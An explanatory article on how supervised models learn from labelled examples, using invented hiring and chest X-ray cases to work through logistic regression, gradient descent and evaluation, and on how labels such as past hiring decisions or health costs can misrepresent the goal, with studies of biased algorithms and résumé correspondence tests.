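# How AI models are trained from labelled examples, and why the data must represent the goal: hiring records and radiology scans

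## How does a model learn from labelled examples?

Supervised learning builds a computer program from examples with recorded answers. Developers gather past cases, attach an answer to each, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs come close to those answers. The adjusted function is the model, which people then apply to cases that have no answer yet. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe supervised learning as the most common way to sort inputs into categories, partly because handwritten rules break when the data change. Firms use such models to filter résumés, and researchers have built many others to read medical scans.

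The answer attached to an example is its label. In the basic procedure, a model learns which output is right for which case only from the labels. The labels therefore have to represent the goal, which is whatever the people who build or use the model want it to judge or achieve. The fitting procedure does not check whether the labels represent that goal.

Two invented cases illustrate the whole procedure. A firm wants help choosing salespeople and has the résumé of an applicant with two years of sales experience. A hospital wants to catch pneumonia sooner and has an archived chest X-ray of a patient who came in with a cough.

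### From a task to a table of numbers

The first step is to define the task. The firm wants people who will do the job well, but its records don't measure that directly, so the managers have to choose a recorded quantity to stand in for it, called the target variable. They could use past hiring decisions, performance review scores, or the number of sales each person closed. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call the target variable arguably the hardest thing to measure in the whole process, since developers often make up the concept for the problem at hand. Suppose the firm chooses its past decisions, hired or not hired, because it has one for every applicant. The hospital chooses whether a radiologist saw signs of pneumonia in the image.

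Next the developers collect examples. They decide which years and branch offices, or which hospitals and scanners, to include. They also choose the features, which are the inputs the model receives for each case. The résumé becomes a short list of numbers, such as years of experience and counts of certain words. The X-ray becomes a grid of perhaps a million brightness values. If the developers leave something out, such as the impression an applicant made in the interview or the patient's temperature, the model can use it only to the extent that the remaining features reveal it. Barocas and colleagues warn that the usual name for this stage, measurement, suggests a camera neutrally recording a scene, when people make subjective decisions throughout.

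Each example then gets a label. For the résumés, a clerk records the firm's decision from the personnel file as 1 for "hired" or 0 for "not hired". The firm hired the applicant with two years of experience, so that résumé gets a 1. For the X-ray, a radiologist looks at the image and records 1 for pneumonia or 0 for none. Somebody has to decide who labels the examples, what else that person may look at, and what happens when two readers disagree. After this, the fitting procedure uses only pairs of features and label, usually written x and y.

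Before fitting the model, the developers split the examples into parts. With 10,000 past applicants, they might put 8,000 into a training set, from which the model learns, and 1,000 into a validation set, on which they compare different versions of it. The last 1,000 form the held-out test set, which they don't use until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. If the patient with the cough had three X-rays, all three should go into the same part, or the test will partly measure how well the model recognises that patient. When examples are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train ten times, each time leaving out a different part to score the model on, and average the ten scores.

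### One training step in numbers

The developers now choose a family of functions and leave some numbers in it open. The open numbers are the parameters, and fitting consists of finding values for them. For the résumé, take logistic regression with a single feature x, the years of sales experience. The model multiplies x by a weight w, adds an intercept b to get z = wx + b, and squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

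ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output ŷ is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Classifying an X-ray requires a larger model, typically a neural network with millions of parameters, but it is built from similar parts. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of one another.

The developers also choose a loss, a formula that turns the difference between prediction and label into a penalty. Developers most commonly use the logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy, for neural-network classifiers, according to *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* (2023). It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, so the penalty is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong label. If the label is "hired", the loss is 0.11 when the model gave "hired" a probability of 0.9,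 and 2.3 when it gave "hired" a probability of 0.1.

Fitting the model then means lowering the average loss over the training set, usually by gradient descent. The computer calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The developers set a learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move. For logistic regression with cross-entropy loss, Jurafsky and Martin derive slopes of (ŷ − y)x for the weight and ŷ − y for the intercept, where ŷ − y is the prediction error and x is the feature.

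Here is one such step for the applicant with x = 2. Both parameters start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The right-hand column shows what the step would have been if the firm had turned the same person down.

| | Label "hired" (y = 1) | Label "not hired" (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error, ŷ − y | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Slope for the weight, error × 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
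| New weight, 0 − 0.1 × slope | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| New intercept, 0 − 0.1 × error | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| New z, weight × 2 + intercept | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Prediction after the step | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The résumé is identical in both columns, and only the label determines whether the prediction rises or falls. This holds for any feature value, because one step changes z by the learning rate times (y − ŷ)(x² + 1), and x² + 1 is always positive. The feature affects only the size of the change. The manager's reason for hiring the applicant doesn't affect the step. Whether he hired her for her sales record or because she was his niece, the label would be 1.

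The X-ray takes more arithmetic, but the error term is the same. The network's last layer is a logistic regression on values from the earlier layers. Training uses the error at the output and the chain rule of calculus to compute a slope for every parameter in those earlier layers. If the radiologist missed a faint shadow and recorded 0, the training step lowers the estimate for this image, and usually for similar ones.

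The computer repeats this for the whole training set, normally many times, and usually averages the slopes over a batch of examples (Jurafsky and Martin mention 512 or 1,024) so that no single example changes the parameters too much. If the learning rate is too high, the updates overshoot the minimum, and if it is too low, training is slow. Gradient descent can find the minimum from any starting point in logistic regression, because the loss surface has a single valley, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

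### What the fitted model converges to

Suppose the next example is another applicant with two years of experience, but the firm rejected this one. Starting from the left-hand column of the table, the step lowers the prediction from 0.56 to 0.49, so the two labels almost cancel out. Now suppose that ten past applicants have identical features and that the firm hired seven of them. The average error over the ten is ŷ − 0.7, so training keeps adjusting the parameters until the prediction is 0.7.

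This is a general result, and it takes only a few lines to prove. Write m for the average label among all cases with the same features x, and p for the prediction that the model gives to those cases. Under squared loss, (p − y)², the expected loss is p² − 2pm plus a term that does not depend on p. Its slope is 2p − 2m, which is zero at p = m. Under logarithmic loss the expected loss is −[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)]. Its slope is −m/p + (1 − m)/(1 − p), and that is also zero at p = m. A flexible enough model can meet this condition separately for every x, so the function with the lowest expected loss is

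f(x) = E[label | features = x]

where E stands for the average over the population from which the examples came. When labels are 0 or 1, this average is simply the probability of a 1. *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (2019), written for particle physicists, gives the derivation in an appendix and describes it as a textbook exercise. An older paper, *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a Posteriori Probabilities*, proves the same for neural networks and adds simulations in which the outputs of several kinds of network came close to the true probabilities.

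This expression contains labels, features and a population, but not the goal. Suppose that nine of the ten applicants would have done the job well, although the firm hired only seven. A model that gave 0.9 would serve the firm better than one that gave 0.7, but its average logarithmic loss on the ten recorded decisions would be higher, at 0.76 against 0.61. Gradient descent would therefore move the model away from the more useful answer, and more data of the same kind would make it do so more reliably.

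The model predicts the average label because of the loss, which is another human choice. Under absolute error, |p − y|, the best prediction is the median label, as the physics guide notes. With seven hires out of ten, the median is 1, so the model would treat all ten applicants as certain hires. Each loss gives a different summary of the same labels, so none can add information about the goal that the labels lack.

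The result assumes unlimited data and an unlimited choice of functions, and real projects have neither. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, so a firm with 8,000 training examples will have no past applicants for most of them. No two X-rays match pixel for pixel. Predictions for new cases therefore have to rely on similar cases, and the family of functions largely determines which cases count as similar. The family can also be too limited to fit the pattern in the data. In a logistic regression on years of experience, the predicted probability can only rise with experience or only fall, so if the firm tends to reject both beginners and people it considers overqualified, no weight and intercept will reproduce the pattern.

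*Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) derives the conditions under which a classifier's estimates approach the true class probabilities as the sample grows. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) observe that the families of functions used in practice are unlikely to contain the true probabilities, and they prove a weaker guarantee. If no simple, smooth adjustment of a model's outputs would lower its loss by much, the model is close to calibrated, which roughly means that about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 have a positive label. They consider it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet this condition. A real model therefore approximates the average label, sometimes poorly, and nothing in the fitting pushes the remaining errors towards the goal.

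Many AI systems in 2026, probably including most that handle text or images, start from a pretrained model, one already fitted to a large body of other data, rather than from zero as in the worked example. Developers then adjust the model with their own labelled examples. Text models are commonly pretrained to predict the next word, so the text itself supplies the answers. Jurafsky and Martin report that recent language systems learn features automatically, without labels, instead of using features designed by hand. The August edition of their *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) has a chapter on transformers (the usual network design for language) and pretraining. A pretrained model typically needs fewer labelled examples because it already computes useful features, but it may also carry over patterns from the earlier data. When the hospital adjusts such a model to detect pneumonia, it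 uses the same loss and gradient step described above, and the radiologist's labels still determine which way the predictions move.

### Overfitting, the test and AUC

A flexible model can lower its training loss by learning coincidences in the training examples. If only one applicant in the file attended a certain small college and the firm hired her, the model can fit her label perfectly by attaching a large weight to the college. This is overfitting, in which the fit to the training examples improves while predictions on new cases get worse. Developers check for it using the validation set. The training loss keeps dropping, while the validation loss typically drops for a time and then rises. A common rule is to stop training when the validation loss starts to rise. Developers also use the validation set to choose the model's size and learning rate.

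Validation scores become less reliable as developers use them to choose between versions of a model, because they pick the version that happened to do well on the validation set. They therefore keep a separate test set, which ideally they use only once. As a post on Google's Policy by the Numbers blog explains, once a team in a machine-learning competition changes its model in response to a score on held-out data, the model depends on those data, and its score on the public leaderboard can keep rising while its true performance stays the same. This matters to the field because test scores on shared datasets have become the dominant way of evaluating models, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts.

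Developers must also choose how to score the model. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is often a poor measure when the cases being sought are rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million social-media posts for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every post "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. Detecting pneumonia in a general archive of chest X-rays poses a milder version of the same problem. One remedy is to report recall, the share of actual positive cases that the model finds, together with precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct.

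Medical studies often report a different number, the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold for raising an alarm varies. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the test set holds three X-rays with pneumonia, which the model scores at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two without, scored at 0.4 and 0.1. The positive X-ray has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one positive and one negative, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would be the same if all the model's probabilities were half as large as they should be.

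In all these measures, "positive" means "labelled positive". The test labels normally come from the same files or readers as the training labels, which is one reason a good test score can be misleading.

### Deployment and monitoring

Once a model passes its test, people have to decide how to use the numbers it produces. The firm's model returns 0.7 for the new applicant with two years of experience, and the hospital's model returns 0.15 for a new patient's X-ray. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to say yes above 0.5, but Barocas and colleagues point out that the threshold should move when one error is worse than the other. Flagging an X-ray is worthwhile when the expected harm of missing a pneumonia exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. This is true when the probability of pneumonia is above c / (c + d), where c is the harm of a false alarm and d the harm of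 a miss. If the hospital judges a miss to be nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and the patient at 0.15 goes to the front of the radiologist's queue. The firm may not set a threshold and may instead interview the fifty applicants with the highest scores. The people deploying a model must also decide whether anyone can overrule its score and whether anyone looks at the applicants ranked below the top fifty, since no loss function settles these questions.

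The mathematics on the previous pages applies to a fixed population, but people and institutions change. When the firm starts selling a different product, or the hospital buys a new scanner whose images are brighter, the average label for a given set of features is no longer what it was in the training data. Monitoring means collecting new labelled cases, scoring the model on them, and retraining or withdrawing it when the scores fall. Someone has to decide how often to do this and who pays for the labels.

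Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a student whom a model marks as likely to drop out. The school offers extra help, the student stays, and the record makes the prediction look wrong. The firm's model can instead make its predictions look right, because managers who see a score of 0.7 may well be more willing to hire, and each hire adds a label of 1 to the file. If the firm retrains next year on those decisions, some of the labels will partly be copies of the model's earlier outputs.

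## What does a label stand for, and how can it miss the goal?

A fitted model approximates the average label among cases with the same features, so its usefulness depends on what the labels stand for. Each label is one recorded value of the target variable, which the developers chose to stand in for the goal. The reference standard is the method by which someone establishes the correct answer for a case, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour. People in the field often call the resulting answers "ground truth". In the two invented cases, these four things look like this:

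| | Hiring salespeople | Reading chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find applicants who will do the job well | Catch pneumonia sooner |
| Target variable | Whether the firm hired the applicant | Whether a radiologist saw signs of pneumonia in the image |
| One label | 1, for the applicant with two years of experience | 0, for an image with a faint shadow that the radiologist missed |
| Possible reference standard | A year on the job, scored by several managers | A panel of radiologists who also have the patient's later test results |

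A label can give the correct value of the target variable and still be wrong about the goal. The 0 for the faint shadow correctly records that the radiologist saw no signs of pneumonia. If the hospital had defined its target variable as "the patient has pneumonia", the same 0 would be a labelling error. So whether the fault is in the target or the label depends partly on how the developers worded the target.

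The reference standards also differ in quality. Pneumonia is a condition of the lungs, and doctors can investigate it in several ways, even if they disagree about some patients. What counts as a good employee depends on what the employer values. A year on the job is a better proxy for this than the hiring decision, but still a proxy, and the firm can observe it only for people it hired.

### How judgment enters the data

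In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst explain how human judgment gets into training data. The widely read essay, posted in 2014 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, covers Title VII, the part of US civil rights law that forbids employment discrimination. It mostly concerns unintended discrimination.

Choosing a target variable requires judgment. An employer who wants the "best" candidates has to define "best" in measurable terms, as Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each version can affect protected groups differently. The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) list four definitions of the "ideal customer": the person most likely to click on an advert, the one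 most likely to buy something, the one who will stay with the company, and the one who will bring in the most profit. According to the slides, this choice can matter far more than the accuracy of the predictions.

Labelling the examples also requires judgment. Deciding whether an email is spam is fairly easy, but deciding whether a past applicant was a good candidate is hard, and employers may simply use their earlier decisions as labels. Barocas and Selbst warn that if an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may learn to discriminate against women or Black applicants. If managers underrated disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues, a model trained on their ratings will learn to predict that such workers perform worse.

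The choice of target also matters legally. On Barocas and Selbst's reading of Title VII, if a screening tool harms one group disproportionately, a court would first ask whether the trait it predicts is relevant to the job. If it isn't, the employer can't defend the tool by showing that its predictions are accurate. They were less hopeful about cases that pass this test, because an employer can justify an unequal effect as a business necessity when the tool predicts job outcomes. Developers design these tools to find correlations with those outcomes, including correlations that earlier prejudice produced.

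### Are the data neutral?

In a draft from August 2015, Barocas and Selbst opened their abstract with the words "Big data claims to be neutral. It isn't." The published abstract drops the two sentences. The law professor James Grimmelmann reached a similar verdict when he reviewed an earlier draft: algorithms are not neutral, Grimmelmann (2014), in *Discrimination by Database*, concluded. The case against neutrality can be set out in three premises:

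1. A trained model reproduces the pattern in its labels, and nothing else in the fitting refers to the goal.
2. People and institutions produced those labels, usually for purposes of their own.
3. An answer given for one purpose serves another purpose only where both call for the same answer.

From these it seems to follow that data are neutral only if the purposes behind them match the goal.

The result in the previous section shows that the first premise holds, at least approximately. The second is true of most records that firms and hospitals already hold, because people made them for purposes other than training a model. For example, a manager needed someone at the counter before Christmas, and a radiologist was answering a colleague's question about a cough. Developers can instead pay people to label examples for their project, and those labellers share the developers' purpose, although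 they can still make mistakes.

The third premise supports a weaker conclusion than the one above, because purposes can differ while the answers agree. A blood sugar measurement is just as usable if the hospital took it only because the insurer demanded it. Only the answers have to match, so a difference in purpose is a reason to check whether they do. Whether data is neutral also depends on the goal. The firm's hiring file is excellent data for predicting what its managers will decide next year, but it may be poor data for predicting who will sell well.

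An accurate record can still be the wrong label for the goal. If a firm rejected an applicant and its file lists her as rejected, changing the entry would falsify it, but the entry doesn't show whether she would have been good at the job. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue further that even perfectly measured and sampled data can lead to unwanted results. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They leave it to the people affected and other stakeholders to judge whether the results should show 5% women. The percentage is correct either way, so the answer depends on whether the goal is to depict current chief executives or to illustrate the occupation without reinforcing a stereotype.

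People can rule out a bad proxy for "a good employee" without completely defining the term. Managers who disagree about whether patience or persistence makes a good salesperson can still agree that being related to the boss doesn't. So data can fail to represent a goal that nobody has fully defined. In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas adds that having to formalise a goal can bring out the beliefs and values behind a project, which gives people something definite to argue about. Still, nobody can certify that a dataset represents "good employees" in full, and where sensible definitions conflict, somebody has to choose between them.

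### Four gaps between the data and the goal

A model approximates E[label | features], the average label in a population for given features. It can therefore miss the goal because of the labels, the population or the features. Labels can fail in two ways, which makes four possible gaps in total.

The developers may have chosen the wrong target. A college that wants successful students might train a model to predict grade point average, an example from Suresh and Guttag. Even if every grade is correct, its predictions will miss any part of success that grades don't measure.

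Even when the target is sensible, some of its recorded values may be wrong. Suresh and Guttag note that doctors misdiagnose women, or fail to diagnose them, more often than men when a condition's symptoms involve self-reported pain. Diagnosis records for such a condition then contain too few positive labels for women, which makes a diagnosis a worse proxy for having the condition in women than in men.

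Even when the labels are right, the sample may be unrepresentative. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a model trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan or India than on those of bridegrooms from North America and Western Europe. Barocas and Selbst describe a similar problem in hiring. If a firm's few successful older employees have different credentials from its many successful younger ones, the model will probably learn the older employees' strengths less well.

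Finally, the features may lack the detail needed to tell cases apart. Employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may be a poor guide to skill. Suppose three in ten applicants from obscure colleges would do the job well, and the college is the only feature. The model gives all ten a score of 0.3, which is correct as an average, but the firm will pass over the three who would do well. Barocas and Selbst point out that members of protected groups attend prestigious universities at lower rates, so this lack of detail harms them more. They add that employers may keep relying on credentials because more detailed information costs money.

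These gaps need different remedies, as Suresh and Guttag show with an invented story. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and collecting more pictures of women improves it. Her colleague has a model trained on human ratings of job candidates, and it seldom recommends women. He adds more women and their ratings to the data, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones. More examples of the same kind usually help when a group is too small in the sample, but they don't correct a wrong target or biased labels, or add missing features.

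### Why random and systematic errors differ

All large datasets contain some wrong labels, and many of these errors do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that a share e of all labels flips at random, regardless of the case. Such errors are label noise. Take cases with a true probability p of being positive. A recorded 1 can arise from a true 1 that didn't flip, with probability p(1 − e), or from a true 0 that did, with probability (1 − p)e. The model therefore learns

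p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

This is a straight line in p that rises as long as e is below 0.5, so the predictions rank cases in the same order as their true probabilities. At e = 0.5 every prediction is 0.5, and above that the order reverses.

Labels are biased when their errors favor or disfavor a group or kind of case. If clerks or doctors record 30% of one group's positives as negatives and make no other errors, a case in that group whose true probability of being positive is p will be labelled positive with probability 0.7p. The model learns this lower probability for the group, provided that the features reveal who belongs to it.

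| True probability | Prediction if 10% of all labels flip | Prediction if 30% of the group's positives become negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

If 30% of the true positives in one group are wrongly labelled negative, a member of that group with a true probability of 0.80 scores 0.56 and falls below an unaffected person at 0.60. For people like the first one, 24% of the labels are wrong (30% of 80%). If 24% of everybody's labels were flipped at random instead, there would be more errors, but the two people would score 0.66 and 0.55 and keep their order.

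The ranking changes because the records lose more of one group's positives than the other's. If they lost 30% of everyone's positives, the errors would still all be in one direction, but the two scores would be 0.56 and 0.42 and the order would stay the same. More data of the same kind would only bring the first person's score closer to 0.56, and that score would look accurate on a held-out test set with the same bias. Barocas notes that models trained on tainted examples would seem to perform well by the standard methods of evaluation.

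Suresh and Guttag write that if measurement only adds random noise, then with enough data a model's parameters converge to the values that correct measurements would give. This holds for numerical labels whose errors average out to zero, because the average label stays the same. The claim is too strong for yes-or-no labels, because random errors in them pull the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. It is also too strong for features, because random error in a feature usually weakens its apparent effect, however much data there is.

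The shrinkage matters when people act on a threshold. The hospital in the last section sends X-rays with a score above 0.1 to the front of the queue. If 10% of its training labels had flipped at random, no prediction would fall below 0.1, and practically every X-ray would go to the front. The hospital could correct for this by raising the threshold to 0.18, the score an X-ray with a true probability of 0.1 would now get, but it would have to know the error rate.

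The formula also assumes unlimited data. Label noise multiplies the difference between two groups' probabilities by 1 − 2e, so true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 end up only 0.04 apart when e is 0.4. Telling the groups apart then takes roughly 30 times as many examples as with clean labels. When e is 0.1, it takes about 1.7 times as many. With few examples, a flexible model can also overfit to individual wrong labels.

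A more serious limit is that errors often depend on the case. Radiologists presumably mislabel faint shadows more often than obvious ones. Suppose faint images have a true probability of 0.80 and clearer images 0.60. If 40% of both the positive and negative labels are flipped for the faint images, while the clearer images have perfect labels, the faint ones score 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56 and fall below the clearer ones. Yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5 do not change, because flipping both kinds of label at the same rate, if it is below one half, never moves a prediction across 0.5. Losing 30% of the positives can move a prediction across that threshold, as the drop from 0.60 to 0.42 in the table shows.

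### Health costs in place of health needs

A well-measured example of a wrong target comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that hospitals and insurers use to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper for their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

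Researchers usually have to study commercial models from the outside, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

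The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

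The model predicted its label, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A check against the label would have found almost no racial bias. The problem was that cost did not match the goal of identifying patients' needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate the needs of Black patients.

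Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect on selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That became the headline figure, but it relies on how ill each patient turned out to be, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

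In a second experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race: one to predict total costs, one to predict avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested all three on a held-out third of the data. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying the patients with the highest costs. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

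Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors undid a small part of the bias, but they report a p-value of 0.83, so the difference may well be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

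Cost didn't match the model's stated purpose, which was to identify complex health needs. It had some justification, because the programmes exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries judged accuracy by cost prediction when it evaluated ten widely used models. Cost would have been easier to defend as a label if saving money had been the only goal, but the evidence indicates that these programmes mainly prevent acute crises and don't reduce costs overall. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that health has no single precise measure, yet several different measures all revealed the same gap, which suggests that a label can miss a goal even when the goal has no exact definition. The replacement label, a count of chronic conditions, is also imperfect because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates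 their illnesses too, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

The study is still a leading example of a badly chosen proxy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists it among the main real-world cases of algorithmic discrimination. A few months after the study appeared, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus proposed in a *Nature* comment that developers first draw a causal model, a diagram of which quantities influence which others. In this case, the diagram would show that access to care affects costs separately from need, so the developers could see the problem before training a model. Kusner and Loftus concede that many diagrams can fit the same data, so choosing one also takes experiments and expert knowledge.

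## What does a model learn from past hire and no-hire decisions?

A firm's hiring file typically records who applied for which job, what they submitted, whom the firm chose, and sometimes which manager made the choice. It can't show how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, because they never did it.

A label of 0, for "not hired", is especially hard to interpret because it covers several different outcomes. The manager may have thought the applicant unfit for the job, liked her but slightly preferred someone else, or filled the post before reading her application. The applicant may also have turned down an offer.

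Job performance is closer to the goal, but these labels exist only for the people the firm hired, so researchers call them selective. Suppose managers usually reject applicants with a long gap in their careers but hire a few who impress them at interview. Those few do well, and a model trained on their performance will overrate other applicants with a gap, unless its features include interview results. The firm's measure of performance can also introduce bias. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers a company that defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

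### Testing employers with invented applicants

Hiring records usually don't show whether the decisions in them were biased. If a firm hired a larger share of its White applicants than of its Black applicants, its managers may have preferred White people, or they may have seen differences in skill that aren't in the records. Researchers avoid this problem with correspondence tests, in which they send employers applications that differ only in signs of group membership, such as the name, and compare the replies.

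*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known test, in which researchers sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They chose first names using Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped those that people in a Chicago survey didn't link to the expected race.

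Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in skill can't explain the gap. A White name raised the chance of a callback by about as much as eight more years of experience.

Better credentials also helped applicants with African-American names less. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, an increase small enough to be due to chance. A flexible model trained on such callbacks could learn to score Black applicants lower on average and to give their qualifications less weight.

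Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge several limits. They measured invitations to interview, so they couldn't work out the gap in job offers or pay. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many Black Americans don't have a distinctive name. The names might have suggested social class as well as race, but they found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. The test covered only jobs advertised in newspapers in two cities, more than twenty years ago.

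Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger and more recent test in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications, up to eight per job, for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name, and also varied sex, age and other traits at random. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

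That gap is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with about 50% in the older experiment. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may discriminate less. They also point out that their applicants received far more replies overall, so a similar gap in percentage points is a smaller proportion of the contact rate. An earlier review they cite found that White applicants typically got 36% more callbacks than Black applicants in recent American tests.

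Firms also differ widely around the average. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical rule that they expect to produce at most about one false positive among the 23. Men and women had almost the same contact rate on average, but some firms favoured men and others women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across firms was 2.7 percentage points.

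What a model learns depends on whose records the developers use. A model trained on one clothing chain's decisions may learn to prefer women, while one trained on a wholesaler's decisions may learn to prefer men. If the developers pool records from many firms, the gender preferences may largely cancel out, but the average preference for White applicants will remain.

The timing of an application also affects its label. In the same experiment, the researchers sent similar applications throughout, but contact rates fell when seasonal hiring ended in the winter of 2019–20 and rose sharply in the last wave, as states lifted their pandemic restrictions. In a real hiring file, two equally good applicants would have different labels because one applied in a busier month.

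### How a cut-off can enlarge the gap

Moderate bias in past decisions can lead to much more unequal selections. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a firm, and 250 in each group are qualified. The hiring panel takes 60% of the qualified men, 40% of the qualified women and nobody else. It hires 150 men and 100 women, so 60% of the hires are men.

The developers train a model on these decisions. Its input data shows which applicants are qualified and also reveals their sex, perhaps through the name or a sports club. The next year, an identical group of 1,000 people applies, and the firm hires the 250 the model scores highest.

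| | Applicants | Panel's hires | Model's score | Model's top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 250 | 150 | 0.60 | 250 |
| Qualified women | 250 | 100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The women's share of hires drops from 40% to zero, although the model has estimated the panel's hiring rates exactly. When the firm ranks applicants by score and sets a cutoff, every qualified woman is behind every qualified man. The selection would be the same if the men scored 0.51 and the women 0.49. If the firm instead held a lottery in which each person's chance equalled their score, it would expect to hire about 150 men and 100 women again.

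The firm might not notice anything wrong. All 250 people it selected are qualified, so their later performance would look fine. The model would also do well on a held-out test set of the panel's decisions. Its AUC would be 0.87 (counting ties as half), compared with 0.83 for a model that gave every qualified applicant the same score, because knowing an applicant's sex helps predict what the panel did.

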